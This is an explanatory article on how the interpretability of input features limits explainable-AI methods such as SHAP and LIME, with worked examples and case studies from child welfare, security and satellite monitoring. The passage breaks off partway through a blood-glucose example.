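# Human interpretability of input features in explainable AI

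## Features, models and explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that aims to make models' predictions understandable to people. Most of its methods explain predictions in terms of a model's features, which are its input variables, such as income and age for a model that scores loan applications, pixels for one that classifies photographs, or words for one that sorts email. A typical explanation lists the features that raised or lowered a prediction, with a number beside each. This list is of little use to readers who don't know what the features are. A feature's human interpretability is, roughly, how well readers of the explanation can tell what the feature refers to and reason about it.

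Each row of the California Housing dataset describes one block of houses, and the usual task is to predict the block's median house price from features such as its location, population and residents' median income. In *Pyreal*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) imagine an estate agent who asks for an explanation of such a model's prediction. Standard software prints labels like "median_income (1.23)", "ocean_prox_inland (0.00)" and "longitude (-122.41)", each with a bar showing its effect on the price. An agent who knows the local market well may still not know what an income of 1.23 means. Such output can even show a negative number of bedrooms, such as −0.58. Zytek and colleagues prefer an explanation that describes the same block as near the bay, in San Bruno, with a median income of $34,231.

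There need be nothing wrong with the model here. The odd values come from the way developers prepare data.

### From raw data to model inputs

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents a model as a function *f* that takes a list of *d* numbers and returns one number. Raw records usually contain words, missing values or quantities in incompatible units, so developers have to convert them into such a list.

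Developers convert some features only so that the model can run. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo et al., 2022) points out that many models cannot process a category such as "near the bay". Developers therefore often use one-hot encoding, which replaces the category with a column for each possible value and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. "ocean_prox_inland = 0" means only that the block is not inland. Many models also cannot process missing values, so developers fill the gaps with estimates (imputation).

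Other conversions improve accuracy. Some models are sensitive to scale and perform badly when one column runs into the tens of thousands and another stays below ten. Developers commonly fix this by standardisation, which subtracts the column's average from each value and divides the result by the column's standard deviation. A value of −0.58 bedrooms then means that the block lies 0.58 standard deviations below the average for bedrooms, which makes sense to the person who wrote the code. Developers may also sort a number into ranges (binning), as Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) describe for age in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. All these conversions produce the model-ready form of the data. The readable form holds the same information in the units and words of its audience. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* contrast an income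 of $50,000 with a normalised income of .67.

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a neural network's inputs and for the many intermediate quantities it computes between input and output. "Learned internal features" is a clearer name for the intermediate quantities. An input such as median income has a name and a unit because somebody collected it, but a learned internal feature comes out of training with neither, and working out what it responds to is a separate research problem. In a review of 106 papers that mention interpretable features, Zytek and colleagues counted 23 that proposed ways to interpret these quantities inside a network.

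### Kinds of explanation

Some models, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with five terms, are designed to be understood without a separate explanation. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls this model-based interpretability and distinguishes it from post-hoc interpretability, where an analyst extracts information about what a finished model has learned. Restricting a model to a simple form can make it less accurate. Post-hoc methods don't change the model's predictions, but they can misdescribe the model, so researchers ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model does.

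Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, for instance that median income matters more than population across California. A local explanation covers a single prediction. The two can differ, since ocean proximity might rank low statewide but still account for most of the predicted price of one block beside the water.

The most common local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. By convention, as Hwang and colleagues explain, the sign shows the direction of the contribution and the absolute size shows its importance. A counterfactual explanation states which variable values led to a score and which other values, with everything else constant, would have led to a different one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening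 the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so that the alternative is the "closest possible world" with the other outcome. Wachter and colleagues add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because some variables are hard for a person to alter. Example-based explanations show training cases that resemble the one at hand.

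Switching to another kind of explanation does not solve the estate agent's problem. "The price would have been lower had ocean_prox_inland been 1" is no easier to follow than a bar chart with that label, and a list of similar blocks is not much help if it gives their bedroom counts as −0.61 and −0.55.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Many attributions rest on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. According to *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the idea into machine learning in papers of 2010 and 2014, and wide adoption followed Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced the family of methods called SHAP. The features are now the participants, and the proceeds are the gap between this prediction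 and a baseline, usually the average prediction. Feature *i* receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all features, and |*N*| is the number of features. *S* is a set of features that excludes *i*, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The value function *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known, so the square bracket is the change in that expectation when *i* also becomes known. The fraction weights this change. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes the features entering a room one by one in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* are already in the room when *i* enters. The Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when *i* arrives.

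The contributions always add up to the prediction minus the baseline:

$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

Two features are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a toy model uses only income (low or high) and location (inland or near the bay), that the four combinations are equally common, and that the model predicts these invented prices:

| | Inland | Near the bay |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | $120,000 | $180,000 |
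| High income | $160,000 | $340,000 |

The block to explain has a low income and lies near the bay, so its prediction is $180,000. The four values of *v* are averages over the table:

- With nothing known, *v* is the average of all four cells, $200,000. This is the baseline.
- With only the low income known, *v* is the average of the top row, $150,000.
- With only the location known, *v* is the average of the right-hand column, $260,000.
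- With both known, *v* is the prediction itself, $180,000.

Two features can be added in two orders, so each weight in the formula is ½. Adding income first lowers the expectation from $200,000 to $150,000, a change of −$50,000. Adding it after location lowers the expectation from $260,000 to $180,000, a change of −$80,000. Its Shapley value is the average, −$65,000. Location adds $60,000 when it comes first and $30,000 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is +$45,000. The two values sum to −$20,000, which equals $180,000 minus $200,000. The order matters because the features interact in this model, where a high income adds $40,000 to the price inland and $160,000 near the bay.

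With a high income, the prediction would be $160,000 higher, as the table shows, not $65,000 higher, as the income contribution of −$65,000 might suggest. The $160,000 figure belongs to a counterfactual explanation, and Molnar's *Shapley Values* warns against confusing such explanations with contributions. The contribution also does not show how actual house prices would change if the residents became richer. Sarpong and Commey note that most attributions describe associations, and that they become causal only under assumptions that few studies state and fewer satisfy.

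The baseline is also a choice. If the block is compared only with others near the bay, the baseline rises to $260,000, location's contribution falls to zero, and income accounts for the whole difference of −$80,000, even though the block, the model and the prediction have not changed.

A harder choice is how to fill in the features that are not yet known, since a model generally needs a value for every input. One option is to draw replacements from the dataset regardless of the known features. With the real housing data, this can place a block in the Pacific by combining a San Francisco longitude with a San Diego latitude. The other option is to draw only values that fit the known features, which is more realistic but requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two options agree only when the features are mutually independent,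 which latitude and longitude plainly are not. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the second option, then often assume independence to compute them.

Computation is the other practical obstacle. The number of groups *S* to evaluate for each feature grows from 256 with nine features to over 500 million with thirty. Software therefore samples the groups or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

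Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. They consider explanations that consist of a base value plus one number for each feature present, and they impose three conditions. The total must equal the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other features are present. Only the Shapley values meet all three. The theorem supports the method, but only once the analyst has decided what the features are and what it means for one to be missing.

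### LIME and the interpretable representation

LIME takes another route to the same kind of output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the observation that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one input. Their method has four steps:

1. Recode the input as a list of parts a person can recognise, such as the words of an email, with a 1 for each part that is present.
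2. Make many altered copies by switching random parts off, convert each copy back into the form the model accepts, and record the model's prediction for it.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the weighted predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

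Here *x* is the input, *f* the model and *G* a class of simple models, of which *g* is one candidate. The function *π<sub>x</sub>* measures closeness to *x*. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*; in the linear version it is the sum of squared differences between their predictions, each weighted by *π<sub>x</sub>*. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients. Longer explanations tend to imitate *f* better but incur a larger penalty. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit of *K* parts and looked for the best fit within it.

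One of those experiments concerned a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. For one message, LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Anyone who reads English can see that these words have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it elsewhere.

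LIME and SHAP are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression in LIME's fourth step yields Shapley values for a particular choice of weights, loss and penalty. With LIME's own settings, it does not yield Shapley values, and the coefficients may not add up to the prediction. Such differences matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state them.

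The most important idea for the interpretability of features comes in LIME's first step, where Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the features a model uses from the "interpretable representation" used to explain its prediction. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, while the explanation refers to the presence or absence of the words themselves. An image classifier may take three colour values for every pixel, while the explanation refers to whole patches of the picture. Lundberg and Lee link the two representations as *x* = *h<sub>x</sub>*(*x′*), where *x′* is a list of ones and zeros marking which words or patches are present, and *h<sub>x</sub>* converts it back into an input the model can process. The list may hold much less information than the original input, because *h<sub>x</sub>* is built around that one input and supplies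 the rest.

Developers can keep the features that give the best predictions and still explain the result in other terms. Someone has to choose those terms, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on the audience. A specialist may understand a small probabilistic network, while a lay reader would prefer a few weighted features. The terms may also not be inputs to the model. A housing model might take latitude and longitude, for example, while the explanation gives a weight to "San Bruno". That weight describes how the prediction changes when the analyst swaps that location for another.

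## What makes a feature understandable

Researchers often call linear models and decision trees interpretable because of their simple form. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that a simple formula may still have obscure inputs. Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The third, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably arrives at a single solution.

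Decomposability requires each input feature to be interpretable by itself, so a linear formula with five terms fails if the terms are anonymous columns or heavily engineered. By this criterion, a linear model can be less interpretable than a deep neural network, because it often needs heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of the network, which tends to work on raw or lightly processed data. A developer may therefore have to choose between a simple formula with obscure inputs and an opaque network with familiar ones.

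Lipton also warned against taking a linear model's weights at face value, even when the inputs are familiar. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Without those indicators, vaccination may partly indicate that a person was already at high risk, so a reader who knows what a flu vaccination is could still draw the wrong conclusion from its weight.

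Not all later authors have kept the requirement that every input be readily interpretable. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) repeats it, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires only that an analyst can examine each component independently. A model with a column called "x12" could meet that standard, because an analyst can plot the effect of x12 without knowing what it is. Lipton never specified what makes an input interpretable.

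### A common phrase with few definitions

In their 2022 review of 106 papers, Zytek and colleagues looked for a definition of interpretable features. They searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers published since 2015 that mention machine learning together with "interpretable features" or a close equivalent, such as "readable features". A broader search of the same venues, for any mention of machine learning and features, returned 13,104 papers.

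Of these 106 papers, 47 stress the importance of interpretable features and 49 propose a method that is supposed to produce them. Only 30 contain a definition or measure of interpretable features, even a brief one or one for a single context. Of the 49 that propose a method, only 18 explain concretely what an interpretable feature is.

The definitions also differ. Seven papers count a feature as interpretable if people selected or engineered it, or if it resembles features that people would choose. Four define interpretable features by contrast with either the internal features that a neural network learns or the outputs of principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original columns with weighted sums of them. Another four tie interpretability to abstract concepts.

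Only one paper, by Yadav and colleagues, measured the interpretability of features directly with users. They gave 35 people on Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value on new data. This tests whether people can compute a feature, which they can do by following the formula without understanding what the result means.

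A search by phrase will miss papers that use terms such as "intelligible inputs" or "semantic attributes", so there are probably more definitions than it found. Definitions are likely to be scarcest for tabular data, the source of most of the examples so far. Of the 106 papers, 80 deal with images, text, time series or learned internal features, and only 26 contain anything concrete about the input features of tabular or arbitrary data.

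### Ten properties

Zytek and colleagues propose replacing the word "interpretable" with a list of properties. They drew the list from their own projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, health care and satellite monitoring, and they don't claim it is complete. They deliberately leave out properties that depend on what a feature means, such as whether it causes the outcome or whether a person can act on it.

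Two of the properties concern a feature's label. A feature is readable if its label uses only vocabulary and codes that its users know. "Age" and "cm" are readable, but "M_miss_DOB" is not until somebody writes it out as "mother is missing date of birth". A feature is human-worded if it is readable and its label is phrased in the way most natural to its users. For example, "gender: male" is human-worded, whereas "Gender is male: TRUE" is only readable.

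An understandable feature refers to something in the world that its users can reason about. Better wording doesn't help when a feature refers to a quantity that people have no intuition for. The results of mathematical operations are usually not understandable unless they are in common use. Many people would probably understand body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, for that reason. An abstract concept combines several measurements, usually through a formula set by domain experts, and takes its name from the users' own language. In online education, "participation" can combine hours of video watched with homework attempts, and "achievement" can combine homework and test grades.

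A feature is predictive if it correlates with the outcome, which a developer can check from the data alone. It is meaningful if users have reason to believe it is related to the outcome. Car colour, for example, would predict top speed if fast cars happened to come in similar colours, but drivers would not see why. Users can also be convinced that a feature is relevant when it predicts nothing.

A feature is trackable if users can trace it to the raw data. They should also be able to tell whether a value was measured or estimated to fill a gap. A feature is simulatable if users can recompute its value from the raw data, so every simulatable feature is also trackable. Zytek and colleagues give the example of "test grade over time", which is trackable because it obviously comes from test grades. But users can't recompute it without the formula, since it might be the slope of a trend line or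 the difference between the latest grade and the average.

The word "simulatable" can be confusing when used for features, because Lipton applied it to whole models. A person might be able to recompute every input of a neural network but not work through the network itself, or calculate the output of a short linear formula by hand without being able to reconstruct any of its inputs.

The last two properties concern the software. A model-compatible feature is in a format the model accepts without an error, and a model-ready feature is in the exact form the developers used in training. Model-ready features are always model-compatible, but the reverse is not true. For example, a regression trained on normalised horsepower would accept raw horsepower and return a badly wrong prediction.

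Zytek and colleagues try out the list on an invented model that predicts a car's top speed from normalised data. Here x12 stands for an engineered column that predicts well and comes with no description. They rate the features as follows:

| | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower | "Color" | "Color is blue" | x12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Human-worded | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
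| Understandable | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Meaningful | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Predictive | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Model-compatible | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Model-ready | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Normalising horsepower makes it ready for the model but no longer understandable, as standardising did with the bedroom counts. A reader also can't tell what a feature named x12 measures, although the model can use it.

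Some of the ratings are debatable. Anyone who can reason about a car's colour can reason about whether it is blue, so "color is blue" seems understandable by the stated definition, and only its wording is awkward. "Normalised horsepower" is not a very natural phrase for a driver either, yet it is rated as human-worded.

Log(humidity) falls between the clear cases. Its label is readable because it describes the operation in known terms, but Zytek and colleagues doubt that the feature is understandable. Whether it is may depend on what the reader wants to know. Since the logarithm keeps values in order, a reader can tell that a higher value means damper air, but most readers can't judge how much damper. They could still recompute the value from a humidity reading if they knew which base of logarithm the developer had used.

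### Missing birth dates and child welfare

The strongest case for keeping these properties apart comes from child protection. Agencies in the United States receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect, and screeners decide which reports to investigate. In 2018 the agencies received 4.3 million reports, investigated 56% of them, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the investigated cases. A missed case can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation can damage a family.

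For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help with these decisions. The model was a LASSO regression, a linear formula whose training pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. It used 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and their outcomes, and past court involvement. It estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home by official order within two years, and screeners saw the result as a score from 1 to 20.

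The researchers first watched three teams of screeners review real past cases alongside their scores. The teams tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own judgement, and one team wanted to know "how we got to the score". The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool that showed the SHAP contribution of each feature, which the screeners called a "factor". Screeners could also use Sibyl to change a factor and see how the score changed, see which factors mattered most to the model overall, and see what past cases with a given score had looked like.

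Twelve data scientists and social scientists tried the tool first, followed by 13 screeners. The participants read case descriptions, looked at the score and the explanations, decided whether to investigate, and answered questions. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and marked the list of contributions as helpful in 91.8% of them, compared with 20.5% for the display of past cases and 16.4% for the what-if tool. No one in either group marked the general ranking of factors as helpful.

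The screeners liked the kind of explanation they got, but many of their complaints concerned the factors in it. They saw over 400 factors, many with a weight of zero or close to zero. Age appeared both as a number and as a set of yes/no columns for age bands, so a band could contribute a great deal while age itself contributed nothing. Statements such as "child has siblings: FALSE" were hard to understand. Zytek and colleagues fixed these problems by showing ten factors at first, merging overlapping ones, and rewording such statements, for example as "child does not have siblings".

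Another complaint could not be fixed this way. For one case, the chart showed that both parents' dates of birth were missing, and a large blue bar indicated that this lowered the risk. A screener commented, "which I can't imagine is protective".

The screener understood what a missing date of birth was. The feature was probably predictive too, because a LASSO regression tends to drop features that don't help. But it was not meaningful, because the screener could see no reason why missing information should make a child safer. Zytek and colleagues don't offer a reason. One guess is that an agency has incomplete records on families it has had little contact with, and that courts seldom remove children from those families. Another possibility, as in the flu vaccination example, is that the weight reflects the other features in the model. A weight in a linear model describes a feature given all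 the others, so missing birth dates could lower the score even if, taken alone, they were associated with higher risk.

A developer could avoid the problem by removing such features. *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) reports that the team retrained the child-welfare model using only features that met its definitions of interpretability, and that the loss of performance was "almost negligible", though the article gives no figures. Zytek and colleagues (2022) describe another drawback, which is that a model limited to features people already find meaningful cannot reveal unexpected relationships, some of which would be worth knowing about.

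The Sibyl study relied on comments and self-reports. The case descriptions were real, with changed names, but the researchers generated the factor values artificially to protect privacy, so they could not measure whether anyone made better decisions. Pairing real descriptions with artificial values may have caused some of the distrust, since screeners complained of discrepancies between the description and the tool. The researchers also did not compare the same model with and without its odd features. One clear example is enough to show that a feature can be understandable without being meaningful, but the study cannot show how often this happens in practice.

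### Getting back to the raw data

Security analysts trying to detect domain generation algorithms had a problem that neither better wording nor more plausible features would have solved. Attackers use these algorithms to stay in touch with the machines they have infected. The attacker and the malware use the same algorithm to generate the same long list of internet domains. The attacker registers one, and the infected machine tries the domains until one responds.

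The detection model used features summarizing logs of the domains each machine looks up, such as the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the domain names. Analysts can easily see why these features are relevant. Most of the generated domains don't exist, so lookups fail, and names generated by an algorithm look random. Zytek and colleagues nevertheless found that the analysts got more use out of the logs. To decide whether an attack was under way, they had to examine the specific domains a machine had looked up, which a count of failures doesn't include. The developers had difficulty identifying the log entries behind a given feature value.

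Satellite operators had a more basic reason to trace values: they needed to find out whether the values were real. In *MTV*, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a tool for six experts at a satellite company whose existing system raised about 20 alarms a day, most of them false. The researchers ran models over five years of readings from 55 spacecraft signals, which covered temperature, electrical power and orientation. The models predicted or reconstructed each signal and flagged the stretches where the actual readings differed most. At the experts' request, the software filled in missing readings by repeating the last valid one.

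A model flagged a stretch of one temperature signal that looked unusual when plotted at six-hour intervals. One expert tagged it "investigate" and wondered whether a gap in the data had caused it. A colleague switched to six-minute intervals, saw a flat line and recognised that the filling rule had produced it. A third expert confirmed this and changed the tag to "normal". Three experts had spent time on an artefact of data preparation while the spacecraft was working normally.

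The satellite experts understood temperature and knew the rule for filling in missing readings, but the plot did not distinguish the filled-in readings from the real ones. Zytek and colleagues report that the experts asked for the filled-in readings to be marked. For this reason, the researchers' definition of trackability includes knowing that a value is an estimate.

### Understanding a feature and agreeing with it

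Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, define understandability more broadly, as the extent to which users feel they know what a feature means and can see why it might bear on the predicted outcome. Knowing what a feature means includes knowing how it is measured. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low, most people would know what the income figure is, but not what "character" refers to or how the bank measured it. Users must also see the feature as a relevant and sensible input, whether or not it causes the outcome.

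In the terms of the 2022 taxonomy, this definition combines "understandable" with "meaningful", and the missing birth dates would meet only half of it. There is a good argument for combining them. Rossberg and colleagues cite interview studies in which people wanted to know how inputs relate to the outcome as well as what they measure. An explanation of a prediction is supposed to connect the inputs to the outcome, and a reader who sees no connection has surely missed something. The screener's complaint about the birth dates sounds more like puzzlement than disapproval.

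The second half of the definition is hard to measure. A focus-group participant suggested that people should rate whether a feature is fair, giving postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example of a problematic one. Rossberg and colleagues rejected the idea because they considered fairness unrelated to understanding. Yet the questionnaire they built on their definition asks people whether the feature "should be used to predict the outcome" and whether it is "fair" that it influences the outcome. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) later used this questionnaire to choose features for models.

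Suppose a borrower knows that a lender's model uses postcodes because they track local incomes, and objects to the model for that reason. The borrower would answer no to both questions and get a low score for understanding. An earlier draft included the statement "I know how a change in the feature's value would impact the outcome", which the borrower could have accepted without expressing approval, but the final version omits it.

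A medical example that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues shows more clearly that someone can fully understand a feature and still disagree with its use. Their model of deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This would baffle a doctor at first, but fewer asthma patients died because they received more aggressive treatment. Doctors who know this understand how asthma relates to the outcome. They should still refuse to use the model to decide who gets treated first, because doing so would take away the treatment that made these patients' risk low.

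The example also shows a limit of asking people about features before a model exists, as Rossberg and colleagues propose. Most people would call asthma a sensible input for predicting deaths from pneumonia, and would expect it to raise the risk.

Understanding a feature therefore includes seeing how it connects to the outcome, but not approving of its use. Readers who see no connection either need an explanation or have found an error in the model. Readers who object to the use of postcodes want a different model and don't need further explanation. Studies that rely on people's reactions can easily confuse understanding with approval. In the Sibyl study, when asked what had made them trust the model more or less, people most often said that the score agreed with the screener's intuition (ten mentions).

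### Understandable to whom

Whether a feature is predictive depends on the data, and whether it is model-compatible or model-ready depends on the model. The other properties all depend on the audience, and sometimes on how that audience uses words. To a data scientist, a "positive contribution" is one that raises the score. To a child-welfare screener, a higher risk score is bad, so "positive" is misleading, and Zytek and colleagues used "risk factor" and "protective factor" instead. Log(humidity) may be natural to a scientist who works with it every day. Whether a lower risk for asthma patients is meaningful depends on whether the reader knows how hospitals treat them. A feature is simulatable only for people who know the formula, and a link to the lookup logs is useless to someone who can't read them.

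Zytek and colleagues distinguish five groups of users. Developers build models and theorists study how they work, and both usually want to see features as the model receives them. Ethicists check models for fairness and accountability, and may need either form. Decision makers, such as the screeners, know their own field but usually not machine learning. People affected by a decision often know neither the field nor machine learning, though they may have the strongest reason to ask for an explanation.

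People in the same user group, such as experts in a field other than machine learning, may want opposite things from a model's features. One of the five projects involved six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, and a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. Some of its features summarised vital signs, for example as an average heart rate. Zewe reports that the clinicians wanted to see how these summaries related to the original values, so that they could spot anomalies, which an average can hide. Learning scientists who worked on online courses instead liked to see related measurements, such as the number of posts a student had written on a forum, grouped under a heading like "participation".

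*VBridge* (2021) describes a tool for clinicians that arranges features in a hierarchy and links explanations to their context. All four clinicians who gave feedback praised the hierarchy because it spared them unnecessary detail, and they also liked the links. They did not want all the raw data at once, and accepted a summary as long as they could see the details behind it.

The reader's purpose also matters. The screeners trusted their own methods and wanted the model to point out things they might have missed, so factors that made no sense to them were a distraction. Zytek and colleagues suggest that people who want to learn about a field may be content with features that are merely understandable. For example, knowing that missing birth dates lower the score is of little use to a screener with five to ten minutes for a case, but it might be a starting point for a social scientist who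 studies how agencies keep their records.

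## Why an explanation depends on its features

After projects in five fields, Zytek and colleagues concluded that machine-learning models are "only as interpretable as their features". They report that confusion over features was a major obstacle in all five. In child welfare it caused most of the distrust, even though people had picked the features by hand and described them in ordinary English. For instance, some users could not see what food aid had to do with the risk to a child.

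None of the projects set out to test the claim, so they are fairly weak evidence for it. There is also an argument for it, which goes roughly as follows:

1. An explanation based on features is a statement about those features and their values.
2. To conclude anything from that statement, a reader has to know what the features refer to.
3. The explanation method does not supply that knowledge.

It follows that the explanation can be no easier to understand than its features.

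Suppose a lender's model relies on a column called x12. An attribution might give x12 a contribution of −0.8, a rule might be "refuse if x12 is above 0.3", and a counterfactual explanation might be that the applicant would have got the loan if x12 had been 0.2. The applicant learns almost nothing from any of these without knowing what x12 means.

A more elaborate set of rules does not help much if the reader cannot understand its conditions. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes falling rule lists, which Wang and Rudin designed with medicine in mind. A doctor checks a series of if-then rules in order, and the probability of disease falls from each rule to the next. If the conditions were written in codes, the doctor would still know that patients who match the first rule are at the highest risk, but not which patients those are.

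### Objections to the argument

An example-based explanation can work without anyone reading the name or value of a feature. If a classifier labels a photograph "cow", for instance, software can show the training photographs that the model treats as most similar. Zytek and colleagues count example inputs among the explanations that use "the language of the model features". That is true of tables, where a similar loan applicant appears as a row of columns, but people recognise a photograph without considering individual pixels. Readers therefore need to understand whatever material the explanation presents, which is usually features. Even with photographs, readers may need a feature to understand why the model treats them as similar. If they all show cows in green fields, the reader can't tell whether the model matched the cows or the grass unless somebody names the feature.

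Developers can learn something from a column they can't identify. If x12 accounts for nearly all of every prediction and the model is suspiciously accurate, an experienced developer will suspect that the outcome has leaked into the inputs. This could happen if the lender's table included a field that staff fill in only after a borrower defaults. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions a simpler use, which is finding out which features the model uses so that developers can delete the rest.

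So a reader can draw conclusions from an opaque feature only about the model or the table. To find out whether x12 is a leak, the developer has to look up where it comes from, and then it is no longer opaque. The argument holds for conclusions about the world outside the model, such as whether this applicant is likely to default and why, which are the ones loan officers and applicants care about.

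Two of the 106 papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed found that uninterpretable features may be preferable where privacy matters, because readable ones can reveal sensitive information. This is a good reason not to make every feature readable. It is also consistent with the view that an explanation depends on its features, since opaque features protect privacy by limiting what readers can conclude from them.

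A developer who kept the original average and standard deviation can convert −0.58 bedrooms back into an ordinary number after running SHAP. This is often sensible, but it relies on the developer's records. The Shapley formula uses only predictions and data, so renaming every column would leave the contributions unchanged. If nobody kept records, or if a column captures a pattern with no readable description, the developer can't recover a readable feature. How well a reader can understand an explanation therefore depends on the features the reader sees, whatever form the model received.

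With these amendments, the argument seems sound, at least for tabular data. But it only sets an upper limit on how well a reader can understand an explanation, because a reader who understands every feature can still misunderstand the explanation.

### Understandable features that mislead

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two sensors. The researchers want to detect a brain signal *s*. One sensor picks up the signal together with some interference *n*, such as the patient's heartbeat, and the other picks up only the interference:

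$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

The best model subtracts one reading from the other and recovers the signal exactly:

$$f(x)=x_1-x_2=s$$

The weights are 1 and −1, so the two sensors appear equally important, but *x*<sub>2</sub> contains none of the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction only by removing noise from another feature. A reader could know exactly what each sensor measures and still wrongly conclude that the signal is present at both. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and might remove the wrong tissue.

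The irrelevant feature can even receive the larger weight. In another of their examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class to be predicted, and the other only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

SHAP does not avoid the problem, although the size of the error depends on how the software fills in unknown features. Suppose that *s* and *n* are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero and equal spread. In one recording, *s* is 3 and *n* is 5, so the readings are 8 and 5, the prediction is 3 and the baseline is 0. The two ways of filling in give these values:

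| | Replacements ignore the known feature | Replacements fit the known feature |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction, only *x*<sub>1</sub> known | 8 | 4 |
| Expected prediction, only *x*<sub>2</sub> known | −5 | 0 |
| Prediction, both known | 3 | 3 |
| Contribution of *x*<sub>1</sub> | 8 | 3.5 |
| Contribution of *x*<sub>2</sub> | −5 | −0.5 |

In the right-hand column, a reading of 8 from the first sensor is as likely to come from interference as from the signal, so the expected value of *s* is 4. The second reading carries no information about *s* by itself, but once the first is known, it lowers the expected value from 4 to 3. Averaging the second reading's effect over the two orders, 0 and −1, gives −0.5.

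Researchers disagree about which column to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend ignoring the known features in almost all cases because, they argue, the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland recommend the opposite for risk management, because unrealistic combinations of values can inflate the contributions of correlated features. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application. They found that one choice worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. In the two-sensor example, neither choice gives *x*<sub>2</sub> a contribution of zero.

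Familiar medical features can also be suppressors. Haufe and colleagues (2024) describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to adjust each reading for what is normal at that age. The model then gives age a weight, and a doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the disease is more common in one age group.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the glucose reading is

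$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

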